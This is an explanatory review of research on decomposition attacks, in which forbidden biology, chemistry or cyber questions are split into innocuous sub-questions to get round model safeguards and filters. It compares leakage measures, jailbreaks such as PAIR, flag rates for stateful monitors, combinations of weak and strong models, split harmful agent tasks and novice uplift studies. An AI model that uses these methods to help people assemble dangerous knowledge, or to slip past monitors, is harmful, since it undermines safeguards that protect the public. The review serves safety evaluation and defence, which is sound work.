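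The harmless prompts may be the most useful part of these benchmarks for anyone worried about decomposition. A developer who is considering refusing more of the component questions can use the harmless prompts to estimate in advance how much legitimate work the new policy would block, provided that the prompts resemble what researchers actually ask.

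## Measuring what many permitted answers reveal together

A refusal benchmark scores each answer separately, so it can give full marks to a payroll system that discloses Ana's salary through two averages. The alternative is to test whether the person asking can answer a forbidden question after the conversation that they couldn't answer before it. If they can, the conversation leaked something, however harmless each reply looked. In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025) turn this test into a measure, apply it to language models and work out what it would take to guarantee a low score.

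They call someone who learns this way an inferential adversary, as opposed to a security adversary, such as a person using a jailbreak. No single answer shows whether an inferential adversary has succeeded, because success depends on all the answers together and on what the person believed beforehand.

Privacy researchers use similar tests. In *MosaicLeaks* (2026), an observer sees only the web searches that an AI research agent sends out. From four searches about a healthcare company, the observer could conclude that a new knowledge management system had cut consultation times by 15%. One search mentioned the figure and others named the system.

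### From beliefs to a leakage score

The measure needs a question with a known correct answer. Let p_before be the probability that the questioner gives to that answer before the conversation, and p_after the probability afterwards. Glukhov and colleagues define impermissible information leakage as

leakage = p_after × log(p_after / p_before)

When information is measured with natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Going from even odds to certainty on a yes-or-no question is a gain of ln 2 nats, or about 0.69.

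A simpler measure would count how often the questioner switches from a wrong answer to the right one, but it would miss changes in confidence. The logarithm of the ratio alone would catch those changes, but it depends only on the ratio. Suppose one person's belief in the correct answer rises from 0.1 to 0.9 and another's rises from 0.001 to 0.009. Both beliefs have grown ninefold, yet the second person still thinks the correct answer is almost certainly wrong. Multiplying by the final belief separates them:

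- 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 0.9 × 2.197 ≈ 1.98 nats
- 0.009 × ln(0.009 / 0.001) = 0.009 × 2.197 ≈ 0.02 nats

One weakness of the formula is that it gives little weight to answers that mislead. Someone might start with a probability of 0.5 on the right answer to each of two questions, and end up certain of the right answer to one and the wrong answer to the other. The leakage is 0.69 nats on the first question and zero on the second, an average of about 0.35, although the person is right no more often than before. A developer who worries only about the successes may accept this, but a positive average leakage doesn't rule out zero or negative uplift.

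### The test on models from 2024

Glukhov and colleagues used WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a public set of multiple-choice questions meant to stand in for dangerous knowledge about biology, chemistry and computer security. Domain experts did not consider its contents explicitly dangerous, so the answers counted as forbidden knowledge only for the test.

The team kept the questions that at least one of two safety filters flagged as unsafe, which left 126 in biology, 283 in chemistry and 335 in cyber security. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which also uses WMDP, puts the full sets at 1,273 questions in biology and 408 in chemistry. The filters therefore flagged about 10% of the biology questions and 69% of the chemistry questions, so the results for the two subjects come from rather different selections.

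A small language model asked the questions, and a larger one with safeguards answered them. The small models were Mistral 7B, Mistral Nemo and Llama 3.1 8B. The larger ones were Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and two versions of Llama with extra defences, one with additional refusal training and the other with unlearning, which is meant to remove selected knowledge from a model. Filters screened both the questions and the answers, and if any filter flagged either one, the small model received nothing.

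The questioner could ask up to six questions in each attempt. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so the team could measure the probability the questioner gave each of the four options before and after. They skipped any multiple-choice question on which it already gave one option more than about 97%. For comparison, they adapted PAIR, a jailbreak method in which one model keeps rewriting a request to get past another model's safeguards.

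On average, decomposition leaked more information than PAIR, triggered fewer flags and took less time. It also turned more of the questioner's wrong answers into right ones. That success rate should be compared with one third, the rate expected from someone who gives up a wrong option and guesses among the other three.

An earlier version of the paper, by Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), gives average leakage for a smaller test with two subjects and one filter.

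| Questioner | Subject | Leakage, decomposition | Leakage, PAIR | Flags per attempt, decomposition | Flags per attempt, PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Biology | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 1.15 |
| Mistral 7B | Chemistry | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 2.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Biology | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chemistry | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.58 |

For someone choosing blindly among four options, a leakage of 0.95 nats corresponds to a rise in belief from 25% to about 81%, and 0.43 nats to a rise to about 55%. These leakage figures are averages, so a few large corrections can dominate them. For example, a single question on which the questioner goes from 1% to 90% contributes 4.05 nats. The difference between decomposition and PAIR is statistically significant in three of the four rows, but for Mistral 7B in chemistry it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.32).

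Glukhov and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because a jailbreak has to both get past the filter and draw out a clear answer to the forbidden question. These aims conflict when the filter rejects the question itself. With decomposition, the questioner can learn something from every reply.

The flag counts are more encouraging for a stateful monitor than for a filter that judges one request at a time. At 0.34 flags per attempt, someone pursuing ten forbidden biology questions would trigger three or four flags, which might be enough to draw attention to the account. At Llama's rate of 0.03, they would probably trigger none.

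Most surprisingly, decomposition remained about as effective against Llama 3.1 70B after unlearning. Unlearning had cut the model's score on the WMDP biology questions from 81.9% to 44.2%, where guessing would give 25%, and its score on the cyber questions from 56.2% to 29.9%. Perhaps the model retained enough general background for the questioner to work out the rest. The team lacked the computing power to tune the unlearning, so a more careful version might protect better. Even this version lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge from 82.4% to 76.0%.

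Decomposition also failed in many cases, mostly because the small model wrote poor questions. Many cyber questions depended on details that the small model left out. In chemistry, more of the questions were about a single fact that no set of simpler facts would imply, and the small model sometimes repeated the original question. Decomposition can reveal an answer only if it follows from other things that the model being questioned will explain.

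All of these systems date from 2024, and later ones do better on tests of hazardous knowledge. Llama 3.1 70B scored 63.7% on the full WMDP chemistry set, whereas Llama 4 Maverick scored 76.5% in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* that larger models within the same family can give permitted answers that are more useful when combined. The method would therefore still work on current models, but the absolute numbers from 2024 are a poor guide to them.

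### A cap on total leakage

A developer could also use the measure to set a target for defence, guaranteeing that any k answers together will leak no more than a fixed amount on average, whichever questions the person asks. The guarantee would cover everyone whose prior beliefs fall within a stated range. Glukhov and colleagues call it information censorship.

Nobody could check every possible set of k questions, so the paper caps how much each answer can leak at ε and adds up the caps. In the simplest case, k answers leak at most k × ε. With a cap of 0.05 nats, 20 answers could leak up to 1 nat. For someone who starts at 25%, a leak of 0.05 nats raises their belief to about 30%, and a leak of 1 nat raises it to about 83%. Real answers may leak much less than the maximum, but answers that each look negligible could still leak a lot in total.

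The calculation assumes that the safeguard has no memory, because the person might ask each question in a new conversation. The developer therefore has to decide in advance how many answers to plan for. Limiting the total to 1 nat over 1,000 answers would require capping each answer at 0.001 nats, and a person with two accounts could still get twice that total.

Simple addition also fails when the answers depend on one another. The full theorem is

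total leakage ≤ k × ε + the dependence of each answer on the earlier ones

The second part is the total information that each answer after the first shares with the answers before it, beyond what the forbidden fact explains. It is zero if the answers are independent of one another given the forbidden fact. Glukhov and colleagues say this could hold when a single true value determines everything the model says on the subject.

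An example adapted from *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the dependence can matter. Suppose a system prints a person's true record beside an invented one, and the two differ on whether the person owns a car. A reader who thought the person equally likely to own a car or not learns nothing about the car from one printout. A second printout repeats the true record, probably beside a different invented one, and the reader can then identify the true record because it appears twice. Each printout leaks nothing on its own, but the two together leak 0.69 nats. In the theorem, k × ε is zero and all the leakage comes from the dependence term. Bai and colleagues prove that systems of this kind can reveal an entire dataset after as few as two runs.

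Dependence can also reduce leakage. In *Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets* (2026), 60 test firms each sent 16 questions about the same product's price and cost, with the figures disguised, and an attacker tried to recover them. The attacker recovered more as the number of questions grew if each question used a new disguise, but recovery stayed near the single-question level if a firm reused one disguise, presumably because the later questions added few new clues. The theorem's dependence term is never negative, so the bound overstates leakage in cases like this.

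### What the cap would cost legitimate users

Glukhov and colleagues propose a safeguard based on a technique from survey research. The system gives its answer with probability t and otherwise returns nothing. To meet the leakage cap ε, t must equal ε divided by the largest leakage that any one answer could cause. If the worst answer takes someone from 25% confidence to certainty, it leaks ln 4, or about 1.39 nats. With a cap of 0.05, t is about 0.036, so the system answers roughly one question in 28.

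Someone who asks such a question 20 times has about a 52% chance (1 − 0.964²⁰) of getting the full answer at least once. The average leakage is then about 0.72 nats, which is below the cap of 1 nat. But about half of those who try get the full answer, and the rest learn nothing. A cap on average leakage therefore gives weak protection if one well-informed person could do catastrophic harm.

The safeguard affects legitimate users in the same way. If an empty reply is useless to them, it cuts the usefulness of answers to the questions it covers to 3.6% of what it was. The developer could spare most users by covering only risky questions, but it would then need to recognise those questions individually, which decomposition makes difficult.

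A cleverer safeguard might do better, but the paper also proves a limit that applies to any safeguard meeting the cap. It measures usefulness as the information that a legitimate user gains from an answer, which can be no greater than the sum of

- the cap, ε
- the uncertainty the user would still have if they already knew the forbidden answer
- whatever the answer reveals in favour of permitted conclusions

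A locksmith's apprentice may want to know exactly what a burglar wants to know. If that knowledge is forbidden, the second amount is zero, and the apprentice can learn hardly more than ε from each answer unless the answer also supports permitted conclusions. The limit barely affects someone asking about bread, because knowing about locks would not reduce their uncertainty. The limit is the smallest sum for any forbidden question, so adding questions to the forbidden list can lower it but never raise it.

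The limit gives formal shape to the choice that developers face between refusing the parts and letting users assemble the whole. It doesn't show how costly that choice would be for a real service. That depends on how much legitimate and forbidden knowledge overlap, which the paper doesn't measure. (Monitors that judge requests together have a related cost in false blocks.)

### Comparison with differential privacy

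The idea of adding up small disclosures comes from research on privacy. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee for people whose records are in a database. It requires that changing any one person's record changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 1.05 when ε = 0.05. Systems usually meet this requirement by adding random noise to what they publish. NIST, the US standards institute, describes differential privacy as relatively mature and reports that the US Census Bureau and large technology companies have used it successfully.

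In differential privacy, the ε parameters of separate releases add up. Twenty releases at 0.05 each give a combined ε of 1, which corresponds to a factor of about 2.72. The leakage cap adds up the same way, but differential privacy needs no extra term for dependence, because its requirement covers every pair of databases that differ in one record. It also doesn't need an estimate of what an attacker already believes.

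That strength is limited when people's records are related. If one person's infection makes their relatives' infections more likely, removing that person's record still leaves clues about them in the other records. Pufferfish privacy, a generalisation of differential privacy, handles such cases by having the designer name the secrets and state what an attacker might believe beforehand. Nuradha and Goldfeld (2022), in *Pufferfish Privacy*, recast it in terms of information, and Glukhov and colleagues based their theorem on that work.

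The leakage cap therefore resembles Pufferfish more than ordinary differential privacy, and it has a similar difficulty with repeated questions. Bai and colleagues prove that Pufferfish guarantees add up simply only if the system also meets conditions much like those of differential privacy. To meet a comparable condition, a chatbot would presumably have to give almost the same answers whether or not a forbidden fact was true. A model that answers factual questions correctly probably could not do that.

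The two fields also differ in what users want. Near, Darais and colleagues, in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, say that a privacy-preserving analysis should reveal useful information about the population. An economist studying wages wants the average, not any one person's salary, so a little noise does little harm. But a chemist may need the specific fact that the developer wants to withhold, and noise would make the answer wrong.

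### From a model's belief to a person's ability

A leakage score measures what one language model inferred from the answers, so it could overstate or understate what a person would learn. A person might learn less from the same answers. Zhang, Knight and colleagues found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) that models working alone often beat the novices using them. But a person might also learn more by asking better questions than an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024, since poor questions caused many of the failures.

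A related study also suggests caution. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve models with the results of studies on people, and every model averaged between 50 and 64 on a scale where 100 is the best match. Those studies concerned attitudes and behaviour around security and privacy, not how people learn technical facts, so the scores don't apply directly here. The theorems also assume that the questioner revises beliefs consistently by the rules of probability, which neither people nor language models reliably do.

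Multiple-choice questions make the questioner's job easier in one respect, because the correct answer is always among the options. A person working alone has to think of the possible answers and know which question matters. Some answers can also be guessed from the wording of the options. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed WMDP biology questions that models could answer from the options alone, leaving 868 of 1,273.

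Even when a correct answer is reached without such hints, a leakage score measures at most knowledge-based uplift. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) distinguishes this from "real uplift risk" in the laboratory.

The choice of baseline may matter even more. Glukhov and colleagues compare the questioner's belief after the conversation with its belief beforehand, based only on memory, so a fact from any textbook counts as leakage. If someone starts at 25% confidence, could reach 85% with a search engine, and reaches 90% with the model, the leakage is 1.15 nats measured from 25% but only 0.05 nats measured from 85%. The formula works with either starting point, so a future study could add a search condition, which is needed to measure uplift over the internet.

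The guarantee also depends on a list of forbidden questions and answers, which is easier to write when the secret is a particular piece of text. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), an attacker sends k ordinary messages to an assistant that holds private text and tries to infer a yes-or-no fact about that text, so the researchers can state exactly what counts as a leak. Dangerous knowledge can't be specified this exactly. A developer can't cap leakage about a route to harm that its experts haven't thought of, and a complete list would itself be sensitive.

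The developer must also specify what the questioner might already believe. If the range of prior beliefs is too narrow, it excludes people with partial knowledge, who may need only one more fact. If it covers everyone, the safeguard must be as strict with all users as it is with the best-prepared attacker. Even then, each score concerns only one forbidden question. A fact can leak the same 1.98 nats to someone who lacks nothing else and to someone who lacks nine other steps, although only the first person can now finish the task.

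## Comparing piecemeal help with what a weaker model can do

Glukhov and colleagues measured how much information a small model gained beyond what it already had. Someone planning harm could also get help from an open-weight model, since anyone can download one and remove its refusal training. Such models are usually weaker than the best commercial ones, but they answer everything. The permitted answers of a safeguarded commercial model therefore add to the danger only if they help the person do more than they could with the weaker model alone.

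### Two models that each pass a safety test

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024; ICML 2025) argues that testing models one at a time is inadequate. Many harmful tasks combine difficult but innocent parts with easy but openly harmful ones. A strong model will help with the difficult parts because nothing in them is objectionable, and a weak model that refuses nothing can do the rest. Both models could pass a safety test on the whole task, since the strong one would refuse it and the weak one couldn't do it.

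The team tested this on several kinds of task, including 300 to write a program with a deliberate security flaw. Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, succeeded on 2% of these by itself. Claude 3 Opus succeeded on none, because it nearly always refused. Together they succeeded on 43%. To check whether dividing the work was enough, Jones and colleagues also had each model do all the parts by itself. Llama succeeded on only 3% that way and Opus still failed every time, so the gain came from combining the two models.

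The gain varied a lot with the weak model. Opus added about 41 percentage points to Llama 2 70B, 25 to Mistral 7B and only 6 to Mixtral 8x7B, although Mistral and Mixtral both succeeded about a quarter of the time on their own. A developer couldn't have predicted these gains from the weak models' own scores.

Claude 3 Opus wrote the tasks and GPT-4 judged the results, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge both as limitations. They argue that a jump from 3% to 43% is too large to be an artefact of the judging. That seems right for Llama, but a six-point gain could more easily be such an artefact.

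They recommend that developers keep testing a model after its release, because every new model creates new combinations. Twenty models form 190 pairs, so in practice a developer would have to pick a few models that are likely to be combined with its own.

### Questions that call for a strong model

Brown and colleagues turned this idea into a benchmark for biology and computer security, called Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (BSD), which they released in June 2025 and revised in April 2026. It measures the strong model's contribution by subtraction:

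misuse uplift = success rate with the strong model's help − success rate of the weak model alone

In this comparison, the weak model takes the place of a non-expert. Brown and colleagues call it a cheap but imperfect substitute, and only trials with people can show how imperfect it is.

The subtraction is informative only with suitable questions, and existing sets were too easy or too innocent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, the set that Glukhov and colleagues used, so nobody would need to split those questions to get an answer from Claude. The new benchmark has three criteria:

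- Weak models can't answer the question. Otherwise the strong model has nothing to add.
- Strong models with safeguards refuse it. Otherwise the person could simply ask.
- Strong models without safeguards can answer it. Otherwise a failure might only mean that the question has no good answer.

To find such questions, the team had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions into more dangerous ones, which produced 4,800 candidates. Three strong models agreed on the answer to 4,042 of them, and Claude refused 1,227 of those. The team then kept only questions that its weak models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral 8x22B, got wrong in at least four of five runs, which left 50 biology questions. (An appendix describes three rounds of generation with 7,500 candidates in total, so the share that survived was 1% or a little less.)

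A model guessing among four options would get at least four of five runs wrong about 63% of the time. If the weak models had been guessing, roughly 780 of the 1,227 questions would have survived the last step, but only 50 did. The weak models could apparently give most of the answers that Claude refused to give, either from their training or by working them out from the options.

Uplift on the final 50 questions is therefore much larger than the average over everything Claude refuses. If a strong model added 25 points on those 50 and nothing on the other 1,177, the average uplift would be about one point. But the average may be the wrong measure, because someone who has already filled the easy gaps in their knowledge will ask about the hard ones.

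Brown and colleagues also checked that the questions test biology. Across ten models that rarely refuse, scores on BSD had a rank correlation of 0.94 with general ability on biology benchmarks. The correlation for WMDP's biology questions was only 0.11.

### Direct and piecemeal scores

The team then asked seven models the 50 questions directly, tried four jailbreaks, and tried splitting each question so that Qwen2.5-7B could combine the answers. Each jailbreak or splitting method was limited to twelve requests to the strong model per question. The piecemeal scores below come from the newer of two splitting methods. The last two columns are subtractions, with 25% as the score for guessing.

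| Strong model | Direct | Best jailbreak | Piecemeal | Piecemeal minus direct | Piecemeal minus guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% | 43.0 | 21.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% | 50.6 | 40.6 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% | 32.0 | 49.0 |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 81.2% | 3.5 | 56.2 |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% | 37.5 | 43.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% | 17.3 | 57.0 |
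| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% | 49.3 | 25.6 |

Splitting the questions raised the score from 3.0% to 46.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 1.3% to 50.6% for GPT-5. It made little difference for o3-mini, which rarely refused. The two Claude models scored low on direct questions partly because the team selected questions that Claude refused. The team did not use GPT-5 to select questions, so its near-total refusal is better evidence of how it handles such questions.

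For four of the seven models, at least one jailbreak did slightly or clearly better than splitting, though the difference for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is too small to matter. The main exception is GPT-5, for which the best jailbreak reached only 18.7%. Splitting may become more attractive if developers keep getting better at stopping jailbreaks, but one or two models are weak evidence for a trend.

GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the component questions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 42.0%, so the safeguards still often flagged even the parts as suspicious. The person asking would have received many refusals, which a stateful monitor could record.

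Splitting a question makes the result worse when the model is willing to answer it directly. Brown and colleagues showed this with GPT-4.1 on the ordinary WMDP questions, where a single direct question scored higher than the combined answers to several partial ones. This rules out the explanation that splitting works simply because the models do more computing per question. The benefit comes from getting answers out of a model that would otherwise refuse.

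Brown and colleagues use the same result to criticise the earlier leakage study, arguing that WMDP is a poor proxy for misuse if models answer its questions anyway. The criticism is only partly fair, because the filters in that study also blocked direct questions.

### Refusals, guesses and the size of the gain

The rise from 1.3% to 50.6% overstates how much GPT-5 helped. The benchmark scores a refusal as zero, but a person who gets a refusal can still guess among the four options and be right 25% of the time. Compared with guessing, GPT-5's answers added about 26 percentage points rather than 49.

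Even the score from guessing may be too low a baseline. In a control experiment, Qwen2.5-7B split the questions and answered all the parts itself, scoring between about 28% and 33%. Compared with the top of that range, GPT-5 added about 17 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 13.

The last two columns of the table rank the seven models in almost opposite orders. Splitting adds just 3.5 points to o3-mini's score from direct asking, the smallest rise of the seven, but a person with its help gets 81.2% of the questions right, 56 points better than guessing, with hardly any ingenuity. The rise from direct asking measures how much help the model's refusals had blocked. Misuse uplift as the paper defines it depends on the person's final score, and it is largest for the models that refuse least. A developer who looked only at the rise would therefore mistake o3-mini for the least dangerous of the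 seven.

Other evaluators have run into the same scoring problem. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risk, reports some results both with refusals counted as zero and with refusals left out. In SecureBio's April 2026 assessment of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions in a test on human pathogens but scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the few it answered. Counting the refusals as zeros would have made Opus 4 look incapable. Leaving them out can also bias the score, because the questions a model answers may be easier than the rest.

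SecureBio also found that GPT-5.5 sometimes began with a refusal and then supplied part of the solution. On several protein-design tasks, its raw score was higher than the share of attempts without a refusal. Scoring every refusal as an empty answer would leave out this help.

### Fifty questions and a shared answer key

The benchmark's answer key comes from agreement between GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3. Models trained on similar text can share a mistake. If these three do, a strong model that makes the same mistake is marked right, and a weak model that answers correctly is marked wrong.

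The filtering makes errors in the answer key a bigger problem, because it selects for questions on which weak models disagree with the key. Suppose the key is wrong for 1% of the 1,227 refused questions, or about 12. If the weak models usually answer those 12 correctly, all 12 pass the difficulty filter and make up almost a quarter of the final 50. Nobody has published an estimate of the real error rate. The high correlation with biology benchmarks is reassuring, although some of it could arise if better models agree with one another more often.

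Fifty questions is also a small sample. The paper gives a margin of 2.2 points for GPT-5's piecemeal score, which presumably reflects variation between repeated runs on the same questions. If we treat the 50 as a sample of all such questions, the 95% margin on a score near 50% is about 14 points either way. GPT-5's true score could then be between about 37% and 64%, still clearly better than guessing. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet the range is about 32% to 60%, so its advantage over a weak model working alone is less certain.

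The evidence for computer security is even more limited, coming from 15 questions. The uplift was smaller, partly because the models refused fewer of the questions when asked directly.

### A larger open model as the baseline

The choice of weak model matters more than any of these problems. Two of the three models used to set the answer key, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3, are open-weight, so someone who wanted the answers could have downloaded a model that already gave them.

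Brown and colleagues tested this by replacing Qwen2.5-7B with larger open-weight models. Qwen3-235B answered 73% of the questions correctly both alone and with GPT-5's piecemeal help. Qwen2.5-72B improved from 68% alone to 78% with that help. Both models did better alone than Qwen2.5-7B did with GPT-5's help, so on these questions a person would gain more from downloading a larger model than from splitting them up for GPT-5. Help from Gemini 2.5 still added 12 points to Qwen3-235B's score and 20 to Qwen2.5-72B's. The team spent less time tuning these experiments, so the gains might be somewhat larger with more tuning.

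Qwen2.5-72B was not new either. It was one of the strong models in Glukhov and colleagues' test. "Weak" and "strong" are relative terms, and a model can go from strong to weak within a year or so.

Two other open-weight models, Kimi K2 and Llama 3.1 405B, appeared to gain much more. Llama rose from 34% to 71% with GPT-5's help. Like the rise from direct asking, these gains are inflated by refusals. Both models refused some of the direct questions, which lowered their starting scores, and modest retraining can remove that kind of refusal.

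A strong model could still help someone who has an equally capable model at home. Brown and colleagues give the example of a person whose own computer produces one token (a word or part of a word) per second, while the developer's service produces 100 per second from the same model. Commercial services may also come with search, private data or other tools. These advantages matter most for long projects and would make little difference on multiple-choice questions.

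The baseline also keeps rising. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the leading closed models are less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. For cyber tasks, *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) cites a July 2026 finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that the lag is four to seven months, down from six to ten months in 2025. There is less evidence for biology, but *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model at the time on a test of practical biology troubleshooting.

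A measurement of misuse uplift therefore goes out of date, and a repeat a year later could find almost no uplift. That result would not be reassuring, because the person would succeed at least as often as before. The closed model's safeguards would also matter less, since the person could get the answers another way.

### Split tasks on newer models

The models in the BSD results are now well behind the state of the art. According to SecureBio's 2026 *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than every human expert on all four of SecureBio's biology knowledge tests. The published summary doesn't mention any tests with split requests, so it doesn't show how much of that knowledge someone could collect in pieces from the safeguarded version.

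The most recent results on splitting come from outside biology. Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, gave seven AI agents 253 harmful tasks in office software, such as tampering with invoices or audit records. Each agent received every task twice, once whole and once as a series of separate requests, with no memory of earlier requests. GPT-4o split the tasks, so the imagined attacker had help from a fairly capable commercial model.

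Six of the seven agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, refused 88 to 96% of the whole tasks but only 6 to 17% of the split ones, even though declining a single request in the series counted as a refusal. The share of tasks they fully completed rose from at most 3% when whole to between 43 and 68% when split. GPT-5 declined about half of the component questions in the biology benchmark. The two studies differ too much for a direct comparison, but safeguards may well be stricter about biology than about invoices.

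Split tasks usually failed because of a mistake in using the software. More capable models didn't always do better. GPT-5.6 Sol completed fewer split tasks than GPT-5-mini, and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer than Claude Haiku 4.5. Kothamasu and colleagues attribute both results to overthinking. They ran the larger models only once each.

A small Llama model without refusal training attempted every whole task in the study and completed none, which the team takes as evidence that the tasks need a stronger model. But the team never tested it on the split tasks as a control. Someone who has already divided up the work could give the pieces to a weak model as easily as to a strong one, which is why Jones and colleagues included this control.

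The results for one of the seven agents, Qwen3-Coder-30B, give an idea of what the control might have shown. This small open-weight model refused fewer than 2% of the split tasks and completed 32% of them. Against that 32% baseline, the other six agents added between 11 and 36 percentage points, rather than the 43 to 68 implied by a baseline of zero.

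## Novices using chatbots for biology tasks on a computer

Brown and colleagues used a weak model in place of a person, so their benchmark can't measure how well people phrase questions or whether they believe the answers. In a study published in February 2026, Zhang and colleagues, a team from the AI data company Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, tested people instead. They gave novices several chatbots to question for hours at a time and compared their results with those of novices who had only the internet.

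### Participants and tasks

The team recruited 57 people and classed them as novices based on their self-reported backgrounds. Ten came mostly from outside science, with degrees in subjects such as English, film and psychology. The other 47 had a scientific or technical background and could program in Python. The novices weren't entirely typical beginners, because some had tested language models before and at least one mentioned past laboratory work.

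| Task set | Type of task | Tasks | Time limit per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Multiple choice, laboratory troubleshooting | 60 | 1.5 hours |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Multiple choice, practical knowledge of pathogens | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Multiple choice, laboratory techniques | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| LAB-Bench | Multiple choice, research skills | 28 | 1.5 hours |
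| World Class Biology | Short written answers | 20 | 6 hours |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | 18 | 4 hours |
| Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark | Programming | 3 | 5 hours |
| Long-Form Virology | Design task in several steps | 1 | 13 hours |

The ten non-scientists worked through the first six sets over two months, and the programmers did the last two, usually one task each. Four-fifths of the tasks had a 90-minute limit, and only one had the 13-hour limit that the paper's abstract mentions.

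Each non-scientist alternated between working with and without models, while the team randomly assigned each programmer to one condition. Participants with models could use Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several others, with the models' safeguards in place. The team added Claude Opus 4 halfway through. These participants could also use a tool that searches the web and writes a report, limited to one request an hour. Participants without models searched the web with AI summaries turned off. Everyone recorded a best guess and a confidence level every half hour.

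### How much the models helped

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as the control group (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They describe the interval as one for an odds ratio, and 4.16 appears to be an odds ratio too. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5% in the control group and just over 17% in the group with models, so the odds were about 0.05 and 0.21, a roughly fourfold difference. Accuracy itself was about 3.4 times as high with models, a gain of 12 percentage points.

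Gains on individual sets were often larger. The average score rose from 5.1% to 27.7% on the Virology Capabilities Test and from 10.4% to 41.3% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. These tests are harder than ordinary multiple choice because an answer counts only if it picks out every correct statement in a list. A blind guess succeeds one time in 16 with four statements and one time in 1,024 with ten. The control group may therefore have done little better than guessing on the virology questions.

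Novices with models did better than the control group on seven of the eight sets. The exception was Long-Form Virology, where they scored 53.4% and the control group 58.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The team had given all participants the key research paper for this task, which left them little to search for. This result hints that a model adds less for people with partial knowledge, who may already have the right document. But the result comes from about 15 people and one task. The team also accidentally left a required section out of the instructions and had to drop three of the ten marking criteria for the last part.

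Ten people produced all the results on the first six sets. An effect this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size could be quite different in another group of ten.

### Experts with less time

Novices with models beat biology experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores. The experts averaged 22.2% on the Virology Capabilities Test and 31.0% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, both below the novices. The experts did better on molecular biology, with 32.5% against the novices' 25.3%.

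The experts could use the internet, but not language models or colleagues. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90, so some of the novices' lead may come from the extra time. The experts did have one advantage, as SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that they answered questions matched to their own specialities in virology.

The comparison shows that a novice with a chatbot and 90 minutes can match an expert with 30 minutes on some difficult written questions. Scale AI suggests in its summary that a few hours with a model can sometimes approximate years of study. That seems too strong, since an expert also knows which problems matter and notices when something is wrong without a list of statements to choose from.

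### Why models alone often did better

On most sets, the best model alone outscored the novices using models. Models alone scored 49.2% on molecular biology, compared with 25.3% for novices with models, and 60.5% on LAB-Bench, compared with 42.2%. In SecureBio's own testing, o3 alone scored 43.8% on the full Virology Capabilities Test. A novice who pasted every virology question into o3 and copied the answer would probably have scored much higher than the participants' average of 27.7%.

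Most participants asked for answers directly. Zhang and colleagues had a language model read participants' written notes and label what they described. It identified direct requests for an answer in 80.5% of cases, attempts to check an answer in 83.1%, and doubt about which model to trust in 51.9%. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. One explanation is that novices saw correct answers but then decided against them, or preferred a wrong answer from another model.

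Another, less interesting explanation is that the "best" model was identified by its score, which participants couldn't have known in advance. They spread their questions widely, and the most popular model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, received only a third of their messages. Wording may also have mattered. Models tested alone were asked for every correct statement, whereas one participant complained that a model looked for the best matches rather than all the possible answers.

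The team's software logged participants' questions to the models, so the team should be able to count how often someone received a correct answer and submitted a different one. The paper doesn't report that count, which would show how much of the gap came from poor judgment.

Humanity's Last Exam was the clearest exception. Novices with models scored 27.8%, compared with 21.1% for the best model alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a back-and-forth with a model is more valuable on open-ended tasks. But the team ended testing on this set early because a few participants had found questions from it online. The set also had only 18 questions, so a lead of 6.7 points is little more than one question.

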